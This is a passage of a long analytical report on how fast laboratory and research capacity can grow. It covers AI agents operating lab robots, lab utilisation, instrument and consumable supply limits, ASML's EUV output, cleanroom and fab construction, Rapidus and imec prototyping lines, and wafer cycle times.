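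The agent plans the robot's movements in the digital twin, where a collision does no damage. The simulation isn't accurate enough for fitting a plate into a tight holder, so the agent practises that on the real robot. It lowers the plate until a force sensor detects contact, nudges it sideways until the force drops, then continues lowering it. Working out every movement from scratch was too slow for the chemistry, so the agent saves successful sequences as ordinary programs, which run without the AI unless something unexpected happens.

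The main test was to make quantum dots, crystals a few billionths of a metre across that glow when light shines on them. The agent designed a 96-well plate with 48 combinations of ingredients and acidity, each in two wells. It sent 236 commands to a pipetting robot. An arm then took the plate through 19 stages of moving, sealing and loading, and a plate reader heated it to 60°C and measured it for eight hours. The brightest wells were among the most alkaline.

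| | What it covered |
|---|---|
| On real hardware | The quantum-dot experiment; loading a plate into a chemical analyser; ten chemical reactions on an existing automated platform; printing and fitting a small plastic vial holder |
| Only in simulation | Rearranging equipment in a sealed glovebox; moving samples between workstations with several robots; delivering samples across the floors of an unfinished building |
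| From people | The scientific goals, instruments, chemicals and stock solutions; some measurements of the equipment; approval of the plan; help when agents disagreed |

The laboratory already had the pipetting robot, arm, sealer and plate reader, and the agents built no instruments or rooms. The most substantial hardware that the agent designed, printed and installed was a vial holder. The system is also intended to start from an empty room, but its layouts for new spaces exist only in simulation.

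The work still matters because software integration can take up much of the buildout time. On the existing chemistry platform, the agent built the twin and a model of 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. Bai and colleagues haven't yet measured how much engineering time the whole system saves. In the made-up schedule from the first section, installation and software took 2 of the 21 months, so removing them would still leave 19. The saving could be larger for a complex automated laboratory.

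Reliability is another open question. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether a step had worked. One successful quantum-dot run doesn't show how often the process would succeed. If each of the 19 handling stages worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 83% of runs would finish without a fault.

### Night-time repairs and idle machines

Utilisation is the share of hours in which a machine does useful work. A laboratory that is open all night can still have low utilisation if its machines are broken or have no samples to process.

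The A-Lab runs overnight without staff, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop it. The system then sends an email and a Slack message to a graduate student, who can log in remotely, check the cameras and try to fix the fault.

Suppose one fault stops a laboratory at 1 a.m. every night. If nobody fixes it until 9 a.m., the laboratory loses eight hours a day and its utilisation can't exceed 67%. If someone can fix 85% of the faults remotely in half an hour, roughly the rate Ginkgo advertises, the average loss falls to 1.6 hours a day and the limit rises to 93%. Better error recovery would add almost 40% to throughput without any new machines.

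A machine can also stand idle because another machine is slower. If filling a plate takes ten minutes and reading it takes five, the plate reader is idle half the time even when nothing breaks. A second filling machine would double throughput at far less cost than a second laboratory.

The other common reason for low utilisation is a lack of work. Automated laboratories pay for their machines and engineers whether or not they are busy. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* that automation shifts costs from 95% overhead to 90% reagents, the chemicals an experiment uses up. That may be true of the extra cost of one more experiment, but the company as a whole had revenue of $20 million and operating expenses of $79 million in the second quarter of 2026. Although some of those expenses have little to do with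 Nebula, reagents are far from being the company's main cost.

High utilisation is of little use if the results are wrong. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported making dozens of new materials in a matter of days. It later corrected its paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

### Public investment in cloud labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in 2026 that it would give $380 million to 20 teams over four years for a national network of programmable cloud laboratories. The network will cover fields such as biology, chemistry, metals and electronics. The Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, is adding about $20 million, mainly to help the teams share data and methods.

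The NSF money averages $19 million per team, or less than $5 million a year. If all the NSF money went on automation at M2PC's price, it would buy about 780 instruments. The number of new instruments will probably be lower, because some of the money will go to laboratories that already exist. *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF* announces up to $20 million for a project that links more than 80 instruments in two cloud labs. Other teams are ordering new equipment, and Caltech, Northwestern and the University of Maryland have commissioned laboratories from Ginkgo.

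Ginkgo puts federal investment through the wider Genesis Mission at $5 billion, though much of that may go to computing and other research. Even if all of it went to laboratories, it would cover only about 4% of the $114 billion needed to fill America's vacant laboratory space with copies of Carnegie Mellon's laboratory.

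## Instruments and the firms that make them

A copy of Carnegie Mellon's cloud lab needs about 200 instruments from many different makers, most of which can fit a few extra orders into their schedules. Filling America's vacant laboratory space with such copies would take about 570,000 instruments, far more than the makers could fit in. If every laboratory tried to expand at once, paying more would mainly move a buyer up the queue, because total laboratory capacity can grow only as fast as the makers deliver.

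### How fast the stock of instruments can grow

Suppose the world has 100,000 instruments of one kind and the makers deliver 10,000 a year. A laboratory that buys ten takes a thousandth of a year's output. Giving every laboratory ten times as many would require another 900,000, or ninety years of output at the current rate, so the makers have to expand before most laboratories can.

If output doubles every year, the makers deliver 10% of the original stock in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third. After n years, total deliveries equal 0.1 × (2^n − 1) times the original stock. Increasing the stock tenfold requires deliveries of nine times the original, so 2^n must equal 91, which takes about six and a half years if no instruments wear out.

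| Year | Delivered that year (original stock = 1) | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 6.4 | 13.7 |

Most of the increase comes near the end. After three years of doubling output, which would be extraordinary for a maker of precision equipment, the world has only 70% more instruments than it started with.

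For other growth rates, total deliveries over n years are a × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g, where a is the first year's output as a share of the stock and g is the yearly growth in output. The table gives the years needed to double the stock and to multiply it by ten.

| Yearly growth in output | Double, output starting at 10% | Tenfold, starting at 10% | Double, starting at 30% | Tenfold, starting at 30% |
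|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 15% | 6.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 12 |
| 30% | 5.3 | 13 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Annual output is a large share of the stock when a technology is young and laboratories are still buying their first machines. This makes it much easier to double the stock, but the growth rate of output matters more for a tenfold increase. If output doubles every year, starting with output at 30% of the stock instead of 10% saves only a year and a half.

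Wear adds little time when output grows fast. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the time needed rises from 6.5 years to 6.7. With output growing at a slower 15%, it rises from 19 years to 23.

Growth this fast would leave the makers with far too many factories. In the seventh year they would deliver 6.4 times the original stock. Once the stock had grown tenfold, replacing a tenth of it each year would require deliveries equal to only the original stock, so about five-sixths of the factories would be idle unless demand kept rising. A maker that expects this will expand more slowly or ask its customers to share the risk.

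Suppliers face even larger swings in orders. Suppose a lens maker's polishing machines last 20 years, so it normally replaces 5% of them a year. To double its output within a year, it has to buy as many machines as it already owns, plus the usual 5%, which is 21 times its normal order.

### Prices, lead times and scarce parts

Makers rarely publish prices or lead times for laboratory instruments, and lead times change with demand. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates for new instruments.

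| Instrument | Rough price | Rough lead time | Inputs that can run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting robot | $10,000 (basic) to $500,000 (large) | Weeks to six months | Precision motors, electronics |
| DNA sequencer | A few thousand dollars (pocket-sized) to over $1 million | Weeks to a few months | Cameras, the maker's own chemicals |
| Mass spectrometer | $100,000 to over $1 million | Two to six months | Vacuum pumps, detectors |
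| Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer | $100,000 (benchtop) to over $15 million (strongest magnets) | Months to several years | Superconducting wire, liquid helium |
| Electron microscope | $100,000 (tabletop) to $10 million | Months to over a year | Vacuum pumps, electron sources, detectors |

Pipetting robots are probably the easiest of these to multiply. Several firms make them, using motors, rails and circuit boards that many other industries also buy. Sequencers, which read the order of the letters in DNA, are harder to multiply because most run only on chemicals from their own maker. Running ten times as many sequencers would take ten times as much of those chemicals.

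NMR spectrometers use a strong magnetic field and radio waves to show how the atoms in a sample are connected. The magnet in larger spectrometers is a coil of superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance only when extremely cold, so the coil sits in liquid helium at about −269°C. Few companies can make the wire or wind the largest magnets.

Helium comes mainly from a small number of natural gas fields, and a breakdown at one large plant can leave laboratories on several continents short. Hospital scanners compete for both the helium and the wire. A laboratory can buy less helium each year by installing equipment that catches the gas as it boils off and turns it back into liquid, but it still has to buy enough to fill the magnet initially.

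Mass spectrometers, which weigh molecules, and electron microscopes need pumps that produce a very good vacuum. Chip factories use similar pumps in large numbers, so a boom in chipmaking could make chemistry laboratories wait longer for this equipment.

A laboratory needs several kinds of instrument, and the scarcest limits any workflow that uses it. If the world had ten times as many pipetting robots but only twice as many electron microscopes, drug screening might grow tenfold, while work that depends on images of single proteins could only double.

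### ASML and the shortage of lithography machines

Lithography machines project the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows them to print the finest patterns. These machines cost about $200 million each. ASML also makes immersion machines, which use a longer wavelength and a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

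ASML did not foresee the present surge in demand. In October 2025, it said only that it did not expect sales in 2026 to be lower than in 2025 (ASML 2025). It reported sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, and in 2026 it expected €44–45 billion for that year, an increase of 35–38%.

ASML raised its production plans during 2026. In April it planned for at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028.

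| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, April plan | at least 60 | at least 80 | – |
| EUV machines, July plan | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study |
| EUV machines, October plan | – | – | 110, plus perhaps a dozen |
| Immersion machines, July plan | about 130 | about 170 | about 220, under study |

The higher targets were still too low to meet demand. ASML said in its October statement that planned supply "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" in 2027 or 2028 (quoted in Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

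ASML isn't accepting those orders yet. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company didn't want to fill its schedule with the first customers to ask and then have to turn away others, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*. The dozen or so extra machines would raise the 2028 increase from 30% to about 44%. Without them, the July plan comes to about 260 EUV machines over three years, worth about $52 billion at $200 million each.

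All the growth in the July plan comes from existing buildings. On that month's investor call, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet said ASML can reach 110 machines a year by using its existing cleanrooms better, partly by shortening assembly times. ASML is also expanding in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't open before 2029, too late to relieve the shortage in 2027 or 2028.

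Better use of existing space can bring quick gains. ASML sold 67 new lithography systems of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, 86 in the second and 113 in the third, a rise of 69% in six months. Part of that rise was recovery from a weak start to the year, and quarterly sales are uneven, so it is a poor guide to future growth.

### Whether suppliers hold ASML back

The weak start to 2026 came partly from a forecast ASML had given Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for its machines. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want, and as Dassen explained on the July call, output of those machines was low in the first half of 2026. ASML and its suppliers had to speed up again just to match 2025's total of roughly 130 machines.

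EUV optics are harder to make. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and Zeiss has to polish those mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre of the right shape. In July, Li (2026) reported in *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* that Zeiss was expanding in Germany to relieve a critical constraint on ASML's output.

Fouquet disagreed in October, telling investors that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor. He had a reason to reassure them, but both accounts may be right. Optics could have been the tightest constraint in the first half of the year, until Zeiss expanded and ASML's own assembly became the slowest step. Suppliers could become the limit again if ASML raises its targets further. Dassen said in July that going beyond 85 machines in 2027 would mean re-examining the whole supply chain.

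### Why ASML doesn't expand faster

ASML has started preparing for 2028 without waiting for orders for all 110 machines. If the AI boom fades, it could be left with staff, parts and buildings it doesn't need. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies quoted by KSL, attributes the fall in ASML's valuation mainly to doubts about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029. To share the risk, ASML now demands down payments large enough, in Dassen's words, "to hurt" a customer that cancels. It will also raise prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*.

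Chipmakers can meanwhile get more from each machine. Dassen estimated that 30% more EUV machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity, because the new models are faster. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use. Many are software, so they take little machine time to install and raise output immediately (ASML, 2026, video interview). Service and upgrades made up 28% of ASML's sales in the third quarter.

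This may be why TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. A shortage of new machines doesn't always mean an equal shortage of what they produce. A laboratory could similarly run more samples on an old mass spectrometer by adding an automatic sample loader.

Lithography is an extreme case, because ASML has no competitor in EUV and each machine is very complex. Makers of ordinary laboratory instruments could probably expand faster. But ASML has rich customers, years of visible demand and a strong reason to hurry, and it still plans to grow by only about 30% a year. If output started at 10% of the stock and grew at that rate, the stock would take about 13 years to grow tenfold. Doubling output every year for six or seven years therefore looks very optimistic for the instruments that are hardest to make.

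### The shortage of tips and bags in the pandemic

Consumables are things a laboratory uses up, such as gloves, chemicals and plastic plates. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments each week needs about ten times as many consumables. If they run out, even new instruments stand idle.

Disposable pipette tips cost a few cents each, but in 2020 and 2021 many laboratories struggled to get them. Pipettes and pipetting robots use a clean tip for each sample to avoid contamination, and COVID-19 testing used huge numbers of them. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas worsened the shortage by shutting plants that made the raw plastic.

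A pipette tip is a small plastic cone, but a new factory for tips needs precise steel moulds, moulding machines and often sterilisation equipment. In 2021 the US government paid the pipette maker Rainin to add capacity for tens of millions of tips a month by early 2023. The worst of the tip shortage lasted roughly two years and eased during 2022, partly because demand for testing fell.

Single-use bioreactor bags, the sterile plastic liners in which drug makers grow cells, became scarce around the time vaccine production grew. Waits of up to a year became common in 2021. Before switching brands, drug makers had to check that chemicals from the new plastic wouldn't leak into the product.

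Many buyers reacted by ordering early and in larger quantities than they needed, which made the queue look longer than it was. By 2023 they had so many bags in stock that they cut their orders, and the makers' sales fell. The down payments ASML requires should discourage such ordering. If laboratories around the world began expanding rapidly, instrument makers would have the same difficulty telling real demand from duplicate orders.

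### How far simpler instruments can avoid the queue

Some instruments have simpler substitutes that use different parts and come from different factories, so they add to the total supply. A large pipetting robot may fill all 96 wells of a plate in one movement, while a basic robot that fills eight at a time needs twelve movements. A dozen basic robots would cost about $120,000, similar to the price of the large one, and could match it on that step, though they would take up more room and break down more often. The dispensers at Nebula that eject droplets with pulses of sound don't use pipette tips.

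Benchtop NMR spectrometers use permanent magnets, so they need neither helium nor superconducting wire. Their weaker fields are good enough to follow many reactions of small molecules, but not to work out the structure of a large protein, because the signals from its thousands of atoms overlap.

A less capable instrument can free a scarce one for the work that needs it. If 80% of the samples that now go to a large magnet could go to a benchtop one, and each sample takes the same time, the large magnet would have five times the capacity for the remaining 20%. Researchers could gain as much by changing the method. They can add a short DNA label to each sample, mix hundreds of samples and read them in one run of a sequencer. Software that predicts the shapes of proteins can also make some electron microscope work unnecessary.

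Second-hand instruments help less than they seem to, because buying one usually just transfers capacity from one owner to another. ASML sold 25 used lithography systems in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with 266 new ones.

Laboratories might also build more of their own instruments. The agents that Bai and colleagues tested could already design and print a vial holder, and an AI could plausibly design a decent pipetting robot from parts that any electronics supplier sells. But the difficulty with a superconducting magnet or an EUV mirror is mostly in making it, and the few companies that can would need time to train more people and build more workshops.

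## Research cleanrooms and chip prototyping lines

Developing new chips requires machines like ASML's and a cleanroom to put them in, where filters keep the number of airborne particles below a set limit. Parts of a modern transistor are only a few nanometres thick, so a speck of dust 100 nanometres across, too small to see, can ruin several transistors.

The biggest cleanrooms are in chip factories, or fabs, and most published figures on cost and building time come from them. A prototyping line uses fewer of the same kinds of machines to develop a manufacturing process before anyone sells the chips.

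### How a cleanroom works

Fans push air through filters in the ceiling, down past the machines and out through a perforated floor. Most of it then returns to the filters. In the cleanest areas the air moves straight down at about 0.4 metres a second and carries particles away before they can settle on a wafer, the thin silicon disc that holds the chips. In a room 3 metres high, this replaces all the air 480 times an hour, compared with six to ten times in an ordinary laboratory. The room's pressure is slightly higher than the corridor's, so dusty air can't leak in. People shed skin and fibres, so they wear hooded suits.

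The international standard ISO 14644-1 grades cleanrooms by particle count. In class N, a cubic metre of air may contain at most 10^N × (0.1/D)^2.08 particles that are D micrometres across or larger, so each class allows a tenth as many particles as the class numbered one higher.

| Class | Particles of 0.5 micrometres or more, per cubic metre | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9 | 35,200,000 | Ordinary indoor air |
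| ISO 7 | 352,000 | Rooms for assembling delicate instruments |
| ISO 5 | 3,520 | A good university chip laboratory |
| ISO 3 | 35 | The space immediately around a wafer in an advanced fab |

Keeping a whole fab at ISO 3 cleanliness would take a great deal of fan power. Modern fabs instead carry wafers in sealed boxes, which robots open only inside the machines, so the rest of the room can be less clean.

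Lithography machines must align each layer of a chip with the one below to within a few nanometres, so the floor must stay almost still. Builders pour a thick, stiff concrete slab, often on separate foundations from the fans and pumps. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that fabs need sites away from highways, airports, railways and earthquake zones. Japan and Taiwan have frequent earthquakes and many fabs, so good engineering can evidently make up for a poor site.

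Machines rinse the wafers after many steps. Ordinary water would leave minerals behind as it dried, so a treatment plant first has to remove almost all the dissolved salts, organic matter, bacteria and particles. VerWey cites estimates that a modern fab uses around five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day.

Some of the gases are dangerous. Silane, which supplies silicon for thin films, can catch fire on contact with air, and arsine is poisonous in tiny amounts. The pipes for such gases have double walls and leak detectors, and other equipment cleans the exhaust.

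All of this has to run continuously. The Texas power failures of February 2021 shut several chip factories for weeks and cost Samsung alone more than $270 million.

### Why most of the money goes on tools

Even with all this engineering, the building costs less than the equipment inside it. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts equipment at over 80% of a fab's capital cost. Exyte is an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, its chief technology officer, Herbert Blaschitz, put the total for a large fab at more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the facility. VerWey gives a wider range, 20–40%, for the building and its supporting systems.

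Blaschitz's example has 430,000 square feet of cleanroom and 2,000 process tools (machines). The facility therefore costs $9,300 to $14,000 per square foot of cleanroom, at least ten times the price per square foot of the M2PC building at Pacific Northwest. The fab's figure also includes the cost of floors outside the cleanroom, which makes the comparison a little unfair. If the total is $20 billion, the tools average $7–8 million each, compared with about $200,000 per instrument, including the rooms, at Carnegie Mellon's cloud lab.

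Cheaper construction doesn't save much. According to Blaschitz, constructing a fab building costs about twice as much in the West as in Taiwan, but the total investment is only about 20% higher because the tools cost about the same everywhere.

The tools also create a lot of building work. They need an average of 50 connections each for things like power, water, gases and exhaust, which adds up to about 100,000 for the whole fab.

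A prototyping line that makes only a few wafers a week still needs at least one of almost every kind of tool a fab has, because each wafer has to go through machines that deposit films, print patterns, etch, clean, polish and measure. A line with a hundredth of a fab's output therefore costs much more than a hundredth of what the fab does.

### How long fabs take to build

VerWey looked at about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 and found that they took an average of 682 days, or 22 months, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Exyte's figures begin earlier, with permits and design, and don't all end at the same point.

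| Source | Place and period | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey | World, 1990–2020 | Construction | Production | 22 (682 days) |
| VerWey | Japan, 1990–2020 | Construction | Production | 19 (584 days) |
| VerWey | The Americas, 1990–2020 | Construction | Production | 24 (736 days) |
| VerWey | Taiwan, 2010–2020 | Construction | Production | 21 (642 days) |
| VerWey | United States, 2010–2020 | Construction | Production | 30 (918 days) |
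| Exyte | Taiwan | Permits and design | Handover to the owner | 19 |
| Semiconductor Digest | Europe | Permits and design | Production | 34 |
| Semiconductor Digest | United States | Permits and design | Production | 38 |

The two American figures agree fairly well. Subtracting VerWey's 30 months from Exyte's 38 leaves eight months for permits and design, about what Northwestern University allows for designing a large laboratory. The average for the 2010s covers only 22 American fabs, so a few slow projects could have raised it considerably.

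Exyte's figure for Taiwan is shorter than VerWey's even though it includes permits and design, probably because it ends at handover, when some tools still have to be installed and adjusted before production can start. If permits and design took five months, the owner would get the building 14 months after construction began, leaving seven months to start production within VerWey's 21.

Blaschitz says building a fab in the West takes twice as long as in Taiwan. Comparing 38 months in the United States with 19 in Taiwan exaggerates the gap, because the American figure runs to a later stage. By VerWey's measure, American fabs of the 2010s took 1.4 times as long as Taiwanese ones. Permits, including those for air quality, explain some of the difference, and so does the experience of Taiwanese builders. Blaschitz says Taiwanese drawings contain half as much detail as Western ones because the builders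 already know what to do.

A fab's size seems to have surprisingly little effect on how long it takes to build. Fabs that could process at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 to 731 days on average, depending on the region, which is close to the average for all fabs. With enough workers, builders can work on different parts of a large site at the same time. A project of the size Blaschitz describes takes 30–40 million hours of work, or about 10,000 people working full time for 20 months. Several such projects at once could easily run out of pipefitters and electricians.

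### Rapidus and its test transistors

A group of companies founded Rapidus in 2022, when Japan had not made leading-edge processors for many years. Its fab in Chitose, Hokkaido, is a prototyping line and the intended site of mass production. Rapidus is developing "2-nanometre" chips, which are named for a generation of technology; no part of the transistor has to measure exactly 2 nanometres.

*Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), a summary by Japan's industry ministry (METI), gives the steps before groundbreaking. Rapidus (2025) gives the dates from groundbreaking to July 2025, and press reports give the later ones.

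| Date | Event | Months after groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | Rapidus chooses the site, signs with IBM and orders its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine | Before the start |
| September 2023 | Builders break ground | 0 |
| December 2024 | The EUV machine arrives | 15 |
| April 2025 | The machine prints its first pattern | 19 |
| June 2025 | More than 200 tools are in place and connected | 21 |
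| July 2025 | Test transistors work | 22 |
| Early 2026 | The first customers receive a design kit | 28–30 |
| November 2026 | Memory cells still don't work, according to press reports | 38 |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Planned start of mass production | 49–54 |

Twenty-two months is quick for such a difficult technology, but Rapidus started with a process it bought from IBM, which had announced it in 2021. More than 150 Rapidus engineers went to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024 to learn the process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. They trained while the builders worked in Chitose, so the training probably added little or no time to the project.

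Rapidus also ordered its most important machine, the EUV machine, early. METI lists the order among the work of the fiscal year that ended in March 2023, and the machine arrived at least 20 months later. If Rapidus had waited until groundbreaking to order it, and delivery had taken as long, the machine would have arrived in May 2025 at the earliest, a month after it actually printed its first pattern. A buyer who ordered today might wait longer, given ASML's long order book.

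TrendForce's *Rapidus Unveils 2nm Progress* (2025) cites Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, as saying that the company printed a pattern within three months of the equipment's delivery, which nobody else had done.

The Japanese government paid most of the cost of Rapidus's prototyping line. METI's yearly limits on support for the company add up to ¥920 billion for the three fiscal years to March 2025, or about $5.9 billion at 157 yen to the dollar. Taipei Times (2024) reports that up to ¥536.5 billion ($3.4 billion) of the final year's support was for the line's equipment, researchers and related work. These are limits, so the company may have spent less, but the total suggests that a new leading-edge line costs several billion dollars before it makes a working transistor.

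The later stages cost much more. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* reports that the limit on state support for Rapidus had risen to ¥2,454 billion by April 2026. Tom's Hardware puts the total needed for stable 2-nanometre production at roughly ¥5 trillion ($32 billion).

### From a transistor to a working chip

A working transistor is an early test of a process. When Rapidus announced its prototype, its president did not disclose how many chips worked, and by July 2026 the company still hadn't published its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. When the line opened in April 2025, Chiang and Hsiao reported in *Rapidus faces yield and customer challenges for 2nm chip ambition* that experts thought even a 10% yield would be a significant achievement for early prototypes. The company's initial target was 50%.

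The next test was SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, whose electrical properties must match closely or the cell loses its data. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says Rapidus needed working cells by summer 2026 and still had none in November, which put it at least months behind. In *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, Shilov (2026) also considers the production date at risk.

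The company has kept that date only for its standard chips. Koike said on 13 November that production would start between late 2027 and early 2028, according to DIGITIMES's *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產* (2026). The more advanced chips for AI data centres will come in the fiscal year that begins in April 2028, or later, according to a Nikkei report cited in Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026).

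Even on the current plan, Rapidus will take more than four years from groundbreaking to production, compared with an average of 19 months for Japanese fabs in VerWey's data. An established chipmaker can often install a process it has already got working elsewhere, as Intel does when it copies its own fabs. Rapidus had the building and tools ready in less than two years, and most of the remaining time is for learning to make the chips.

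### NanoIC, an extension to a working laboratory

Imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, already had one of the world's best chip research lines when it began to expand. Its NanoIC project is for technology beyond the 2-nanometre generation. The budget is €2.5 billion, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026). The EU is paying €700 million, national and regional governments are together paying another €700 million, and ASML and other companies are paying the remaining €1.1 billion.

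Imec announced in May 2024 that it would host the NanoIC pilot line and opened a 2,000-square-metre cleanroom extension 21 months later, in February 2026. Rapidus took almost the same time to go from groundbreaking to test transistors, but imec was still waiting for the extension's most important machine at the opening and has yet to build another 4,000 square metres of cleanroom. *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* (2026) reports that more than a hundred new tools will follow over five years, some at partner institutes in other countries.

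Imec was waiting for ASML's newest kind of EUV system, High-NA, which collects light over a wider angle to print finer patterns. It costs about $400 million, according to a Reuters figure that TrendForce cites, or roughly a seventh of the whole budget. ASML and imec had planned in 2023 to install one in Leuven. Imec began preparing the room in September 2025, announced the machine's arrival in March 2026 and expected to have it tested and ready for regular use by the last quarter of 2026.

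Preparing for, installing and testing this one machine was therefore due to take 13 to 15 months, at a centre with experienced staff and a close relationship with the maker. Rapidus's three months ran only from delivery to the first printed pattern, and its machine was an older, better understood type.

Meanwhile imec's researchers could keep working, because the older part of the line stayed open and imec and ASML had another High-NA machine in a joint laboratory in the Netherlands. Outside designers could also start early, using a design kit that lets them lay out circuits for future chips on a computer. Imec updated the kit in October 2025 and added SRAM to it. An extension can be useful before it is complete, because its first new tools can fill gaps in a line that already works.

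### A university cleanroom

Much of the research on new sensors, light sources and quantum devices doesn't need EUV lithography. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced its MIT.nano building in 2014 and opened it in October 2018. The building cost about $400 million, roughly the price of imec's High-NA machine alone. It has roughly 200,000 square feet of floor space, so it cost about $2,000 per square foot, close to what Eli Lilly paid for its genetic medicine institute in Boston. Smaller university cleanrooms in existing buildings can cost far less.

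MIT.nano took about four and a half years from announcement to opening, longer than the average fab, even though it is much smaller. MIT had to fit the building into the middle of a crowded campus and had no chip customers waiting. After the opening, it still had more tools to install and move from older laboratories.

University researchers often draw patterns by scanning a beam of electrons across the wafer. This is far too slow for a factory, but it doesn't need a mask, the expensive plate that holds the pattern in ordinary lithography. A student can change a design in the morning and start making it in the afternoon. A simple device with a few layers may be ready in days or weeks, so the cheaper cleanroom can have the shorter turnaround time. But researchers can't use it to make a modern processor or to test whether a new transistor would work in one.

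### Wafer cycle time

A wafer's cycle time is the time from its first step on the line to its last. Ishimaru, who works at Rapidus, says this is nearly six months for an advanced processor. Rapidus wants to sell faster manufacturing, so it has a reason to choose a high figure, and other estimates start at around three months. Including design, testing and packaging, Ishimaru estimates that a chip takes about three years from concept to shipment.

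An advanced wafer goes through about a thousand steps. Spread over six months, or about 4,300 hours, that is a little over four hours a step, although many steps take only minutes. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, so each waits for the other 24 to finish. The lot then waits for transport and for the next machine to become free.

Rapidus plans to make 25,000 wafers a month. If each wafer took six months to make, the fab would hold 150,000 unfinished wafers at any time. A second fab run the same way would hold another 150,000 and double total output, but each wafer would still take six months.

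Extra machines can shorten the queues if the company leaves some of them idle. In the simplest model of a queue, a job waits on average u/(1 − u) times as long as the machine takes to process it, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 90% busy, the wait is nine times the processing time, and at 50% it equals the processing time. Real fabs schedule wafers better than this model assumes, but they have the same trade-off between idle machines and waiting time. Leaving tools idle half the time is expensive when they cost $7–8 million each. Even with no queues, a wafer still has to go through every step.

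A research line can speed up an urgent lot by giving it priority at every machine, but this delays the other lots. It can also avoid machines that process wafers in batches. Rapidus processes every wafer singly, so it doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill up. In a simulation that Ishimaru presented, this cut cycle time by 40–60%, which would shorten six months to between two and a half and three and a half months. But a furnace can process a hundred wafers at once, so a line that processes them one at a time needs more machines for the same throughput.

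The biggest saving usually comes from skipping steps. To test a transistor, engineers can leave out most of the wiring layers above it. Rapidus had transistor results 12 days after starting its first lot, according to Converge Digest. At that pace, engineers could run fifteen such experiments one after another in the six months a complete wafer takes.

For small test circuits, engineers can multiply experimental capacity without another cleanroom by putting more experiments on each wafer. A lithography machine usually prints an area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres and repeats it across the wafer, so one set of masks has room for about 30 different designs of 5 by 5 millimetres. Engineers can also vary the temperature or chemistry between wafers in the same lot.

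Some faults appear only in a nearly complete chip, so finding them still requires a long pass through the line. An SRAM cell needs more layers than a single transistor but fewer than a processor. If each attempt took two months and engineers needed the results before starting the next, Rapidus could have made eight attempts between July 2025 and November 2026. A second fab would have let it try more variations in each attempt, but the number of successive attempts would still have been eight.

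## Pilot plants

Makers of chemicals, fuels and metals often test a new process in a pilot plant before they build a factory. Gertenbach and Cooper (2009), in *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot*, advise designing the pilot plant as a small version of the commercial one, because an enlarged copy of the laboratory apparatus would hide many of the problems a pilot plant is meant to reveal. They work for Hazen Research, a company that designs and runs pilot plants.

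### A reaction from flask to tank

A hypothetical reaction shows what changes with size. A chemist adds one ingredient to another in a one-litre flask, and the reaction releases 200 kilojoules of heat per litre, enough to warm the same volume of water by nearly 50°C. Coolant around the flask carries the heat away.

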